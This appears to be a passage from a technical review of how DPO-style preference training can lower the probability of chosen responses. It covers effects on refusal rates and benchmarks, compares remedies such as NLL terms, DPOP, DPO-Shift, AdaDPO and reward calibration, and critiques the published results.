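These rates are for the training prompts, and the falls on the test prompts were similar. The loss decreased throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought training was going well. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices didn't cause the falls.

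Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the fall in refusal rates. Adding an NLL term on the chosen response worked. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labeled answers, which came from a variety of models, also worked, and the chosen responses gained probability. The third method kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, the pairs whose two responses had the least similar hidden embeddings. It raised refusal rates more than the NLL term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

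Filtering also cut the training data by a factor of 20, which could itself have limited the damage, so training on a random 5% of the pairs would be a useful control. But the kind of pair does seem to matter. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. The pairs of two non-refusals made up less than 30% of the data, but training on them alone did about as much damage as training on the full dataset.

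That last result also complicates the comparison with "No" and "Never". If probability always moved to answers with the opposite meaning, training on two harmful answers should have produced more refusals. The experiment shows that near-identical preferences can undo safety training, but the single-token theory doesn't fully explain how.

A developer on a similar project could start by removing pairs whose two answers have the same safety label. This requires no embeddings because the judge has already labeled the answers.

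### Short runs and long runs

The refusal result doesn't mean developers should always prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. In Shi and colleagues' DPO runs, win rates rose early in training even as the chosen responses became less likely.

The same kind of fall in probability can become harmful if training continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* compared DPO with SquaredPO, a variant designed to limit the fall. Both methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's on 512 held-out posts.

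| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass, SquaredPO had reduced the fall in the chosen responses' probability but showed no visible benefit, scoring 29.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.924 on MT-Bench, against 29.6 and 7.925 for DPO. After four passes, the DPO model was much worse than the model it started from. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. A developer therefore can't expect more passes of DPO to reverse the fall.

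These runs used a β of 0.01, which restrains the model only weakly, so the damage might appear later at the usual 0.1. SquaredPO's win rates were barely above 50%, so the experiment is weaker evidence that short runs help than that long runs do harm.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the probability of the chosen response can fall without reducing performance as long as the margin over the rejected response keeps growing, although the result may be suboptimal. But a growing margin is not enough to show that the fall is harmless, since DPO's loss also fell in the refusal experiment while the models became less safe.

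### Factual tests against open-ended answers

Some researchers report that keeping the chosen responses probable helps on factual tests but hurts open-ended answers. The claim goes back to Shi and colleagues' 2024 study of two Command R models from Cohere. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each loss. They tested factual recall on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

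The link between higher likelihood and better recall also appeared when GPT-4o graded the answers, while the best win rates on open-ended prompts came at a moderate likelihood. The link is a correlation across training settings. It could also arise because settings that change a model less tend to preserve both its factual knowledge and the likelihood of the chosen responses, even if neither affects the other.

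Won, Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly in *Differential Information* (2025). Their method, DPO-PG, adjusts each update to raise the probability of the chosen response without raising that of the rejected one. They trained Mistral 7B on two instruction datasets and scored its open-ended answers on Arena-Hard and WildBench.

| Dataset | Method | Arena-Hard win rate | WildBench rating |
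|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | DPO, four values of β | 18.5% to 23.4% | 1141.7 to 1146.9 |
| Magpie-Pro | DPO-PG | 19.6% | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO, four values of β | 25.4% to 30.0% | 1136.9 to 1148.7 |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO-PG | 24.0% | 1130.1 |

On Arena-Hard, DPO-PG did worse than all but one of the DPO runs in the table. It did better on eight question-answering benchmarks, and the pattern was similar with Gemma-2-9B. However, Won and colleagues summarized the question-answering results by ranking the methods, which doesn't show how large the gaps were. The eight benchmarks also include school math and common-sense reasoning, so they don't measure factual memory alone.

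Won and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks reward many qualities at once, so learning them spreads probability over a wider range of answers and lowers its peaks at the chosen responses. They see displacement as part of learning such tasks, not as a defect.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. It trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured their average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. N-DPO, its method for conserving the two responses' combined probability, kept the chosen responses' likelihood roughly steady on Llama.

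| Model | Method | Change on benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Before training | – | 18.2 |
| | DPO | −2.80 | 23.7 |
| | DPO with NLL term | +3.88 | 20.1 |
| | N-DPO | −0.98 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | – | 18.8 |
| | DPO | −3.25 | 21.7 |
| | DPO with NLL term | +0.53 | 4.1 |
| | N-DPO | +3.04 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | Before training | – | 4.5 |
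| | DPO | −1.58 | 9.0 |
| | DPO with NLL term | −4.89 | 2.7 |
| | N-DPO | +0.72 | 9.9 |

The NLL term produced the expected trade-off on Mistral and an extreme version of it on Llama, but on OLMo it made both scores worse than DPO's. N-DPO beat DPO on both scores for all three models.

The NLL term may have hurt performance on AlpacaEval so much because it trains the model to copy the chosen responses, and many of UltraFeedback's chosen responses are probably worse than what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already writes. N-DPO, by contrast, only discourages changes in the pair's combined probability. If this is right, an NLL term is safest when the chosen responses are at least as good as the model's own answers.

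### Drift toward answers outside the data

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three tendencies of DPO. The likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses instead of improving chosen ones, and probability spreads to responses that are not in the data.

They demonstrated all three with a small network that chose among ten responses to four prompts. Four responses served as chosen responses, four others were always rejected, and two never appeared in training. The eight responses used in training each started with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses gained probability at first, but over hundreds of training passes they began to lose it to the two unseen responses.

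To explain this, Yan and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. The slope for the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. As the rejected response becomes rare, its slope grows without limit, while the chosen response's slope goes to zero.

This exaggerates the imbalance, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the tiny π(y_l|x) that makes the slope steep cancels out. Both responses keep DPO's usual weight, βσ(−βM). Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their loss has equal slopes for the two rewards, but DPO's loss also has equal slopes with respect to its implied rewards.

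A milder imbalance does exist. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.4 for a chosen response with probability 0.6 and almost 1 for a rejected response with probability near zero. The toy experiment therefore shows that the drift can happen, but the infinite slope doesn't explain it.

Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on math problems, using either each model's own solutions or solutions from elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of test solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

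| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| From the dataset | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | From a weaker model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| From the dataset | From a weaker model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Using the model's own solutions as both the chosen and rejected examples worked best, and the rejected solutions' log probability fell most slowly in those runs. This fits the idea that a slower fall does less harm. But the 33B model got its second-best result from training on none of its own solutions, which the theory doesn't predict.

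In the refusal experiment, pairs of the model's own answers did a lot of damage. These results probably differ because Yan and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem, took the best and the worst, and discarded problems whose solutions were all good or all bad. Sampling from the model is useful when the two answers differ in the quality that training is meant to improve.

Slowing the fall also has limits. Yan and colleagues gave the chosen and rejected responses separate values of β and lowered only the rejected response's. Scores for writing poems stopped improving once that value was below about 0.08.

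### What to record during training

The log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses need separate curves, ideally on held-out pairs as well as training pairs, because the gap between them can grow even while both fall. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium's average gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 over 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. The chosen responses' log probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while the rejected responses' fell from −258.9 to −436.9.

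New samples from the model show where the lost probability has gone. At each checkpoint, a developer can sample answers to a fixed set of prompts and record their log probabilities under both the current model and the reference model. The average difference between these log probabilities is an estimate of the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization at different levels of this divergence for DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A steadily growing divergence is therefore a reason to test the model more often. Reading some of the samples is just as important, because log probabilities don't show whether a new answer is a paraphrase or a mistake.

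Shi and colleagues recommend two further measurements, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each step. One is entropy, which is high when the ten tokens are about equally likely. In their DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and win rates often began to fall at about the same time as entropy did. This rise and fall may reconcile Won and colleagues' view that DPO spreads probability out with Ren and Sutherland's finding that, over eight passes, it concentrates probability. The other measurement is the ten tokens' total probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but this total shrank, so the model became more likely to pick unsuitable tokens, which can make it mix languages.

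Answer length needs to be tracked separately from likelihood, because Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the likelihood of the chosen responses and the length of the model's answers. The correlation coefficients were −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model.

The most important thing to record is the model's behavior on held-out prompts, which should cover what the training is meant to improve and what it must not damage, such as refusals, factual recall and open-ended answers. With 300 prompts, a refusal rate near 75% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop like those in the refusal experiment well before training ends, but not a change of one or two points.

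### How to read the patterns

If the likelihood curves and the model's behavior support different conclusions, the behavior is the better evidence. The curves are most useful for finding the cause of a problem and choosing what to change.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down, behavior better | Training is working as intended | Continue |
| Both down, behavior better | Displacement is benign so far | Continue, but save checkpoints |
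| Both down, behavior worse | Catastrophic displacement or too much training | Return to an earlier checkpoint and look for pairs with two near-identical responses |
| Both up, margin shrinking | The chosen weight is too high | Reduce the NLL term or other chosen weight |
| Chosen steady or up, open-ended answers worse | The model may be copying mediocre responses | Improve the chosen responses or reduce the NLL term |
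| Top-ten entropy rises, then falls | Over-optimization may have begun | Compare checkpoints from before and after the turn |
| Top-ten total probability shrinks | Output is becoming more random | Read samples and consider stopping |
| Answers grow longer as win rates rise | The judge may be rewarding length | Repeat the comparison with a correction for length |

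## Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

When a fall in the chosen response's probability does harm, a developer can change how strongly the loss acts on the chosen and rejected responses. Most published remedies raise the chosen weight d_w, lower the rejected weight d_l, or set the ratio between them, which is always 1 in DPO.

Several calculations below reuse the pair whose chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Its disentanglement band runs from a ratio of 1.2 to 3.33. The chosen response becomes less likely if a remedy leaves the ratio below 1.2, and the rejected response becomes more likely if a remedy pushes the ratio above 3.33.

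### A constant push on the chosen response

The usual way to add an NLL term to DPO is

L = −log σ(βM) − λ log π(y_w|x).

As in CPO, the NLL term adds a constant λ to the weight on the chosen response, while the gradient from the DPO term shrinks during training. The NLL term therefore comes to dominate, and late training resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses.

How soon this happens depends on whether the code sums the NLL term over tokens or averages it. The table uses β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and a chosen response of 200 tokens, so averaging is equivalent to summing with λ = 0.001.

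| Margin M | DPO's own weight | Ratio d_w/d_l, summed NLL | Ratio d_w/d_l, averaged NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 8.4 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 17.8 | 1.08 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 112 | 1.56 |
| 80 | 0.00003 | about 6,000 | 31 |

At the first step, the summed NLL term supplies four-fifths of the push on the chosen response. The averaged term supplies 2% at the start, 36% at a margin of 40 and 97% at a margin of 80. In the example pair, the averaged version is inside the band only while the margin is between about 29 and 54. At smaller margins the chosen response's probability falls, and at larger margins both responses' probabilities rise. The summed version starts above the band and never enters it.

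Losses with a hinge switch to SFT abruptly. In SLiC-HF, one of the losses whose weights Chen and colleagues derive, the rejected weight is 1 while the margin is below a target and 0 once the margin exceeds it. The chosen weight is 1 + λ below the target and λ above it, so a pair that has passed the target trains the model only on the chosen response.

Published recipes use very different coefficients. Meta trained Llama 3 with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and according to its technical report, the term keeps the output's formatting stable and stops the chosen responses from losing probability. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B gives a much lower search range for λ, 0.00001 to 0.001, but Nvidia also used a much smaller β, between 0.0003 and 0.003. If both terms sum over tokens, Nvidia's range covers starting ratios from about 1.01 to 7.7, and Meta's setting gives 5. A developer who copies λ from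 a recipe should therefore copy β too.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known controlled test of the NLL term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled solutions to math problems from Llama 2 70B Chat, using those with the right final answer as chosen responses and those with a wrong one as rejected responses. They averaged the NLL term over tokens and gave it a coefficient of 1. After one round of training, the model solved 73.1% of GSM8K problems with the term and 61.8% with DPO alone.

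An NLL term suits that setting unusually well because the chosen solutions came from the model itself and had correct answers, so imitating them was unlikely to make the model worse. The term also protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment. It is riskier when the chosen responses may be worse than the model's own answers, as with UltraFeedback and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### A penalty that acts only below the reference

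DPO-Positive (DPOP) pushes the chosen response up only when it needs protection. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Smaug*, after finding that DPO tends to lower the chosen response's probability when the two responses differ in only a few tokens. Let R_w and R_l be the implied rewards before multiplication by β. The loss is

−log σ(β[R_w − R_l − λ max(0, −R_w)]).

If the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, R_w is zero or more, so the penalty is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO. If it is less probable, the expression in square brackets becomes (1 + λ)R_w − R_l, and the ratio d_w/d_l rises from 1 to 1 + λ.

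For example, suppose the chosen response has fallen by 4 and the rejected one by 14, with β = 0.1 and λ = 5. DPO's weight on both sides is 0.027. Under DPOP, the chosen weight is 0.439 and the rejected weight is 0.073. The rejected weight almost triples because the penalty is inside the logistic function, so a fall in the chosen response increases the weight on both sides.

If the gradients stayed fixed, the chosen response in the example pair would stay close to its reference level while the rejected one gradually fell. The ratio is 1 when the chosen response is above that level, which makes it fall, and 6 when it is below, which makes both responses rise, so the two phases alternate. DPOP thus avoids the NLL term's late drift into imitation, since nothing pulls the chosen response far above the reference.

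However, the floor can be too high for some chosen responses. If the chosen responses include both an excellent and an acceptable answer, as in the previous section's example, DPOP penalizes the model for shifting probability from the acceptable answer to the excellent one. This is most likely when the reference model was trained with SFT on the same chosen responses.

Pal and colleagues used DPOP to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. This shows that DPOP works at a large scale, but not how much of the score came from the penalty. Their direct comparisons with DPO are better evidence of the penalty's effect. DPOP outperformed DPO even on datasets whose paired responses had little text in common.

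A related approach limits how much probability the chosen and rejected responses can lose together. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show that the DPO loss also follows from an optimization problem that restrains the model only on the answers in the dataset, and whose solution tends to lower the probability of both responses. They add constraints that tie the pair's probabilities under the trained model to those under the reference model. For instance, if a constraint fixed the sum of the two log probabilities, the chosen response's log probability would have to rise by 5 whenever the rejected one's fell by 5. Enforcing this strictly could require the model to memorize the chosen response. If the rejected response's log probability fell by 50, a chosen response that started at −60 would have to reach −10. Such a constraint makes more sense as a penalty with an adjustable strength.

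### Pushing the rejected response less

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implied reward by a number f, usually between 0.5 and 1:

−log σ(β[R_w − f R_l]).

The rejected weight becomes f times the chosen weight, so d_w/d_l is always 1/f. For the example pair, any f between 0.30 and 0.83 puts the ratio inside the band.

Their theorem compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. To first order and at the start of training, the chosen response's log probability ends up higher by an amount proportional to

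(1 − f) g_w·g_l,

and the margin changes by an amount proportional to

(1 − f)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

Lowering f helps the chosen response if the chosen and rejected gradients have a positive inner product. It also slows the margin's growth if that inner product is smaller than the squared norm of the rejected gradient. In the example pair, setting f to 0.75 turns the chosen response's change from −0.2 to +0.1 and cuts the margin's growth from 2.6 to 1.9.

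Yang and colleagues checked both conditions on UltraFeedback's test set with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. Lowering f therefore helps the chosen response on average but hurts it in more than a quarter of pairs, because in those pairs pushing the rejected response down raises the chosen one. They suggest giving each pair its own f but did not try it.

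Values of f very close to 1 also had a visible effect. At f = 0.99, the chosen responses were clearly more probable than under DPO, and the model ranked almost as many test pairs correctly. A ratio of 1.01 can matter over many steps because DPO-Shift's loss rises when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, while DPO's loss doesn't change. If both fall by 100, the quantity inside the square brackets drops by 1 at f = 0.99 and by 10 at f = 0.9, so minimizing the loss pushes against a shared fall.

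By the same arithmetic, f must not exceed 1. At f = 1.05, a shared fall of 200 raises the bracketed quantity by 10, so training can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried this value on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B were trained on UltraFeedback for one pass with different values of f. GPT-4o scored their responses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, from 1 to 10.

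| f | Ratio d_w/d_l | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.00 | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Low values of f clearly hurt, and it is doubtful that values near 1 help. On Llama, three of the ten fixed values tested beat DPO, by at most 0.23. On Qwen, none did, although some schedules that varied f during training scored slightly higher. Picking the best of many settings would produce gaps of this size even if f made no difference.

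Yang and colleagues' other tests favor their method by design. At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so DPO's log probability was about 1.4 lower per token. DPO-Shift is meant to make such responses more probable, so this result confirms that it works as intended but is only weak evidence about the quality of new answers. In the head-to-head comparison, the judge model received the dataset's reference answer and instructions to reward similarity to it.

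*ACPO* applies the same asymmetry to models that take images as well as text. It scales down the rejected reward and leaves the chosen reward unchanged. Displacement may be particularly harmful in these models, because when a chosen description becomes less likely, the words in it that match the image can become less likely too. The model may then write what such descriptions usually contain instead of what the image shows.

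### Penalties that stop

A constant f weakens the downward push on every rejected response, including those the model still generates often. A gated penalty keeps the full push at first and reduces it once the rejected response is improbable enough.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* uses the rejected response's own probability as the gate. SLiC-HF uses the margin, which is a poorer signal because a pair can have a small margin even when both responses have become extremely unlikely. In the example pair, cutting the rejected weight to half of the chosen weight gives a ratio of 2, which is inside the band. Cutting it to a quarter gives a ratio of 4, and the rejected response's probability starts to rise again. Some increase is harmless if the response is already very rare, but a developer who wants a toxic answer to stay rare should check that the gate doesn't let it become common again.

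Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and push very improbable rejected tokens back up. Their argument is that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so driving their tokens toward zero can damage grammar and reasoning that the model needs elsewhere. For each rejected token of probability p, the loss includes

0.1 × [log(1 + e^(−log p − 1.25))]^2.5,

averaged over the tokens. Before the factor of 0.1, this penalty is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5, 2.1 at 0.1 and 21 at 0.01.

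SLIME also has an NLL term with a coefficient of 0.1 and a preference term that depends on the difference Δ between the two log probabilities:

max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)).

SLIME's preference term is zero once the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by 1.5. After that, the loss only raises the probability of the chosen response and of the least likely rejected tokens, so training tends to turn into imitation of the chosen response, as it does with an NLL term.

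The preference term could also have no effect on many pairs from the start of training. SLIME has no reference model, and its formula for Δ uses the log probability of the whole response. If the chosen response starts with a log probability of −60 and a longer rejected one starts with −75, Δ is 15 and the preference term does not train the model on that pair. Code that averages log probabilities over tokens would avoid this.

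Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and report that SLIME did better than DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They used LoRA and started from base models they had fine-tuned on a separate third of the data. But they ran DPO and SimPO with one fixed setting each, while SLIME has eight hyperparameters, at least one of which they studied in an ablation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SLIME would beat a well-tuned DPO run.

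### Sparing the tokens that good answers share

A rejected response is rarely wrong in every token. A math solution with one error contains many correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of all of them. Token-level weights concentrate the penalty on the tokens that make the answer worse.

*GAW-PO* calculates these weights once, before training. Each rejected token t gets a score s_t, the larger of its gradient's inner products with the pair's chosen gradient and with the dataset's average chosen gradient. The weight is

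w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|),

where max|s| is the largest absolute score in that response. If three tokens have scores of 6, 0 and −3, their weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62.

Dividing by the largest score keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token therefore receives only part of DPO's penalty, although the paper describes the weights of conflicting tokens as close to 1. In effect, GAW-PO cuts the penalty by about half overall, with moderate differences between tokens.

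The weights often fall where a reader would expect. In one example, the prompt required a JSON array and no other text. The rejected answer put the array inside a code block and included a made-up drug combination. The marker that opened the code block and the first tokens of the made-up combination got large weights. The correctly copied drug names got small weights, as did the marker that closed the block, which is predictable once the block is open.

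Computing a separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for each token would be far too slow, so *GAW-PO* attaches a small adapter to the model and computes gradients only for the adapter's parameters. It computes the inner products for all the tokens of a response in one pass. For about 209,000 pairs, this took 63 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 40 for one training run. Developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data and starting model, so the extra computing time matters less if they plan to tune other settings.

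In the main comparison, OLMo 3 7B averaged 42.0 on 11 benchmarks with GAW-PO, 41.0 with DPO and 39.9 before preference training. The 1-point gap between GAW-PO and DPO is weak evidence that the token weights help, because the learning rates differed: 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. When both used 10⁻⁵, they behaved similarly at the usual β of 0.1.

The methods' results diverged at low β. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, and this was higher than DPO's best at any β. DPO's full penalty on rejected tokens seems to become destructive when β holds the model only weakly to its reference.

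The paper's uniform-weight control is DPO-Shift with f = 0.489. It averaged 45.7 at β = 0.002, where plain DPO had collapsed. Yet in Yang and colleagues' runs, f = 0.5 gave the worst MT-Bench scores of any value. The difference in β may not fully explain these results, because the models, data and tests also differed. Still, a smaller rejected weight should help most when little else restrains the model, and may only slow learning when the run is already stable. A developer who lowers f should therefore also retune β.

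Random token weights between 0 and 1 gave an average score of 44.5, lower than uniform weighting, so token weights can do harm if they emphasize the wrong tokens. Using a separate average gradient for each of four clusters of chosen responses barely helped, scoring 47.9 compared with 47.8 for a single average.

Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) finds shared tokens with less computation by comparing the model's input embeddings, which are the same wherever a token appears. If the correct calculation contains a "2" anywhere, AAO treats a wrong "2" in the rejected answer as shared and spares it from the penalty. In the *GAW-PO* comparison, AAO averaged 40.5, slightly below DPO. TIS-DPO, which estimates each token's importance from the difference between two contrasting models, averaged 41.3 but requires obtaining those models first.

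*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens to limit the effect of wrong preference labels, not to protect the chosen response. It lines up the two responses position by position and gives the chosen and rejected token at each position the same weight, based on how their probabilities rank within the batch. This reduces the influence of suspicious positions but keeps the ratio of chosen to rejected weight at 1.

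### AdaDPO: a ratio that grows with the margin

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give the two implied rewards separate coefficients, β_w and β_l. They keep β_l = β and set

β_w = β × [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] / [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Training treats β_w as a constant at each step, so no gradient flows through it. The ratio d_w/d_l then equals β_w/β_l.

Their reason for this choice is close to Yan and colleagues' argument that DPO's slope is steeper for the rejected response's probability than for the chosen one's. It has the same weakness, since the difference cancels out when the model's parameters are updated. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to log probabilities and that AdaDPO deliberately unbalances them. The rule can still be useful, because many pairs need a ratio above 1.

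The formula as written is unusable for long responses. With a margin of 10, the ratio would be e^10, or about 22,000. The version in their experiments therefore averages each implied reward over tokens before taking the ratio, and caps the result at 2. The steps for one pair are:

1. Compute R_w/n_w − R_l/n_l, the difference between the implied rewards per token.
2. Exponentiate it, and replace anything above 2 with 2.
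3. Multiply β by the result to get β_w, and keep β_l = β.
4. Compute the DPO loss with these two coefficients.

If both responses have 100 tokens and their implied rewards are −4 and −14, the difference per token is 0.10 and the ratio is 1.11. The ratio would not reach the band's lower edge of 1.2 until the margin had grown from 10 to 18, and the chosen response would fall before then. If the rejected response has gained on the chosen one, the ratio drops below 1, and AdaDPO works against the chosen response instead of protecting it, because it pushes that response up less than it pushes the rejected one down.

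Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with four learning rates and four values of β for each method.

| Measure | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, best setting | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected, best setting | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Arena-Hard, best setting | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MT-Bench, best setting | 8.01 | 8.03 |
| Settings with the higher length-corrected score | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
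| Settings with the higher uncorrected score | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The results across all 16 settings are more convincing than the best scores, which differ by about one standard error. AdaDPO won in 13 of the settings, which would be unlikely by chance if they were independent, but they share the same data, model and test prompts. Its advantage is mostly in the length-corrected score, and its answers were shorter in 12 of the 16 settings, so the advantage may come as much from shorter answers as from better ones.

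The cap also matters more than the paper suggests. At β = 0.01, the length-corrected score was 43.7 with a cap of 1.5, 44.2 with 2 and 40.5 with 2.5. The paper calls this range robust, but the drop from 44.2 to 40.5 is about twice AdaDPO's advantage over DPO. With a cap of 10, the score was 34.9. The paper leaves AdaDPO's effect on likelihood displacement to future work, so these results don't show that AdaDPO keeps the chosen response probable.

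### Reward calibration: aiming for the middle of the band

Reward calibration measures the gradients and sets the ratio accordingly. Chen and colleagues designed it as a wrapper for any loss with known weights. Its target is r* = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the log probabilities of both responses and the loss's weights, and take their ratio r = d_w/d_l.
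2. Estimate the norms of the two gradients from the output layer or the last trained adapter, and take their ratio r*.
3. Smooth the logarithms of these quantities over recent steps, because single batches are noisy.
4. Multiply the chosen response's gradient by √(r*/r) and divide the rejected response's gradient by the same number.

Calibration changes the gradients of the loss but not its value. In the example pair, DPO has r = 1 and the target is r* = 2, so calibration multiplies the chosen weight by 1.41 and the rejected weight by 0.71. If both weights start at 1, the chosen response's change rises from −0.2 to +0.57 and the rejected response's from −2.8 to −1.13. A further safeguard limits the correction to keep the ratio within the current batch's estimated band.

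Training time rose by 3% on average for Mistral-7B with adapters, and by 18% for Pythia-410M with all parameters trained. Performance was nearly the same for smoothing settings from 0.5 to 0.999, so this setting needs little tuning.

### Was calibration repairing a broken run?

The most striking result comes from Mistral-7B, which Chen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback for one pass and tested on six benchmarks.

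| Loss | Average without calibration | Average with calibration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | +12.18 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | +19.81 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | +0.39 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | +0.15 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | +0.01 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 0.00 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | −0.05 |

Only DPO and DDRO improved by more than half a point, and their scores on the separate tests suggest that something had gone wrong before calibration. The baseline in the next table is Chen and colleagues' comparison model, apparently Mistral-7B before preference training.

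| Test | Score from guessing | Baseline | DPO | DDRO | Calibrated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, mostly ten options | A little over 10 | 30.23 | 11.66 | 11.66 | 30.31 |
| ARC, mostly four options | About 25 | 60.32 | 22.70 | 22.70 | 60.92 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varies by task | 44.68 | 29.12 | 29.12 | 44.83 |
| MuSR | Varies by task | 41.93 | 41.53 | 35.71 | 41.67 |
| MATH | About 0 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
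| GSM8K | About 0 | 36.69 | 37.60 | 0.00 | 38.21 |

DDRO's scores look like a complete collapse. It solved no math problems and did about as well as guessing on MMLU-Pro and ARC.

DPO's scores are stranger because on three tests they match DDRO's to two decimal places, which two different working models would almost never do. Two broken models could match by always picking the same option, but DPO's scores on the other three tests are normal, and a model that can solve 38% of GSM8K's problems should not be guessing on ARC's school science questions. An evaluation error, or a mix of results from different checkpoints, seems more likely than a model that is broken on only some tests.

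A longer run also suggests that one pass of DPO did not ruin the model. When Chen and colleagues trained with DPO for two passes, the average was 36.84 without calibration and only 36.93 with it. The learning rate was constant, so after its first pass the model in the two-pass run should have been in much the same state as the model at the end of the one-pass run. If the first pass had ruined the model, a second would probably not have restored it.

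On the three tests where uncalibrated DPO scored normally, calibration changed its score by between −0.23 and +0.61. The gain of 12.18 points is therefore poor evidence of how much calibration improves a DPO run that already works. DDRO's recovery is better evidence that calibration can stabilize an unstable loss, though this evidence comes from one run.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points, with DPO gaining 0.48. DIL-BCE gained the most, but its ratio already stayed inside the band, so the theory gives no reason to expect this gain.

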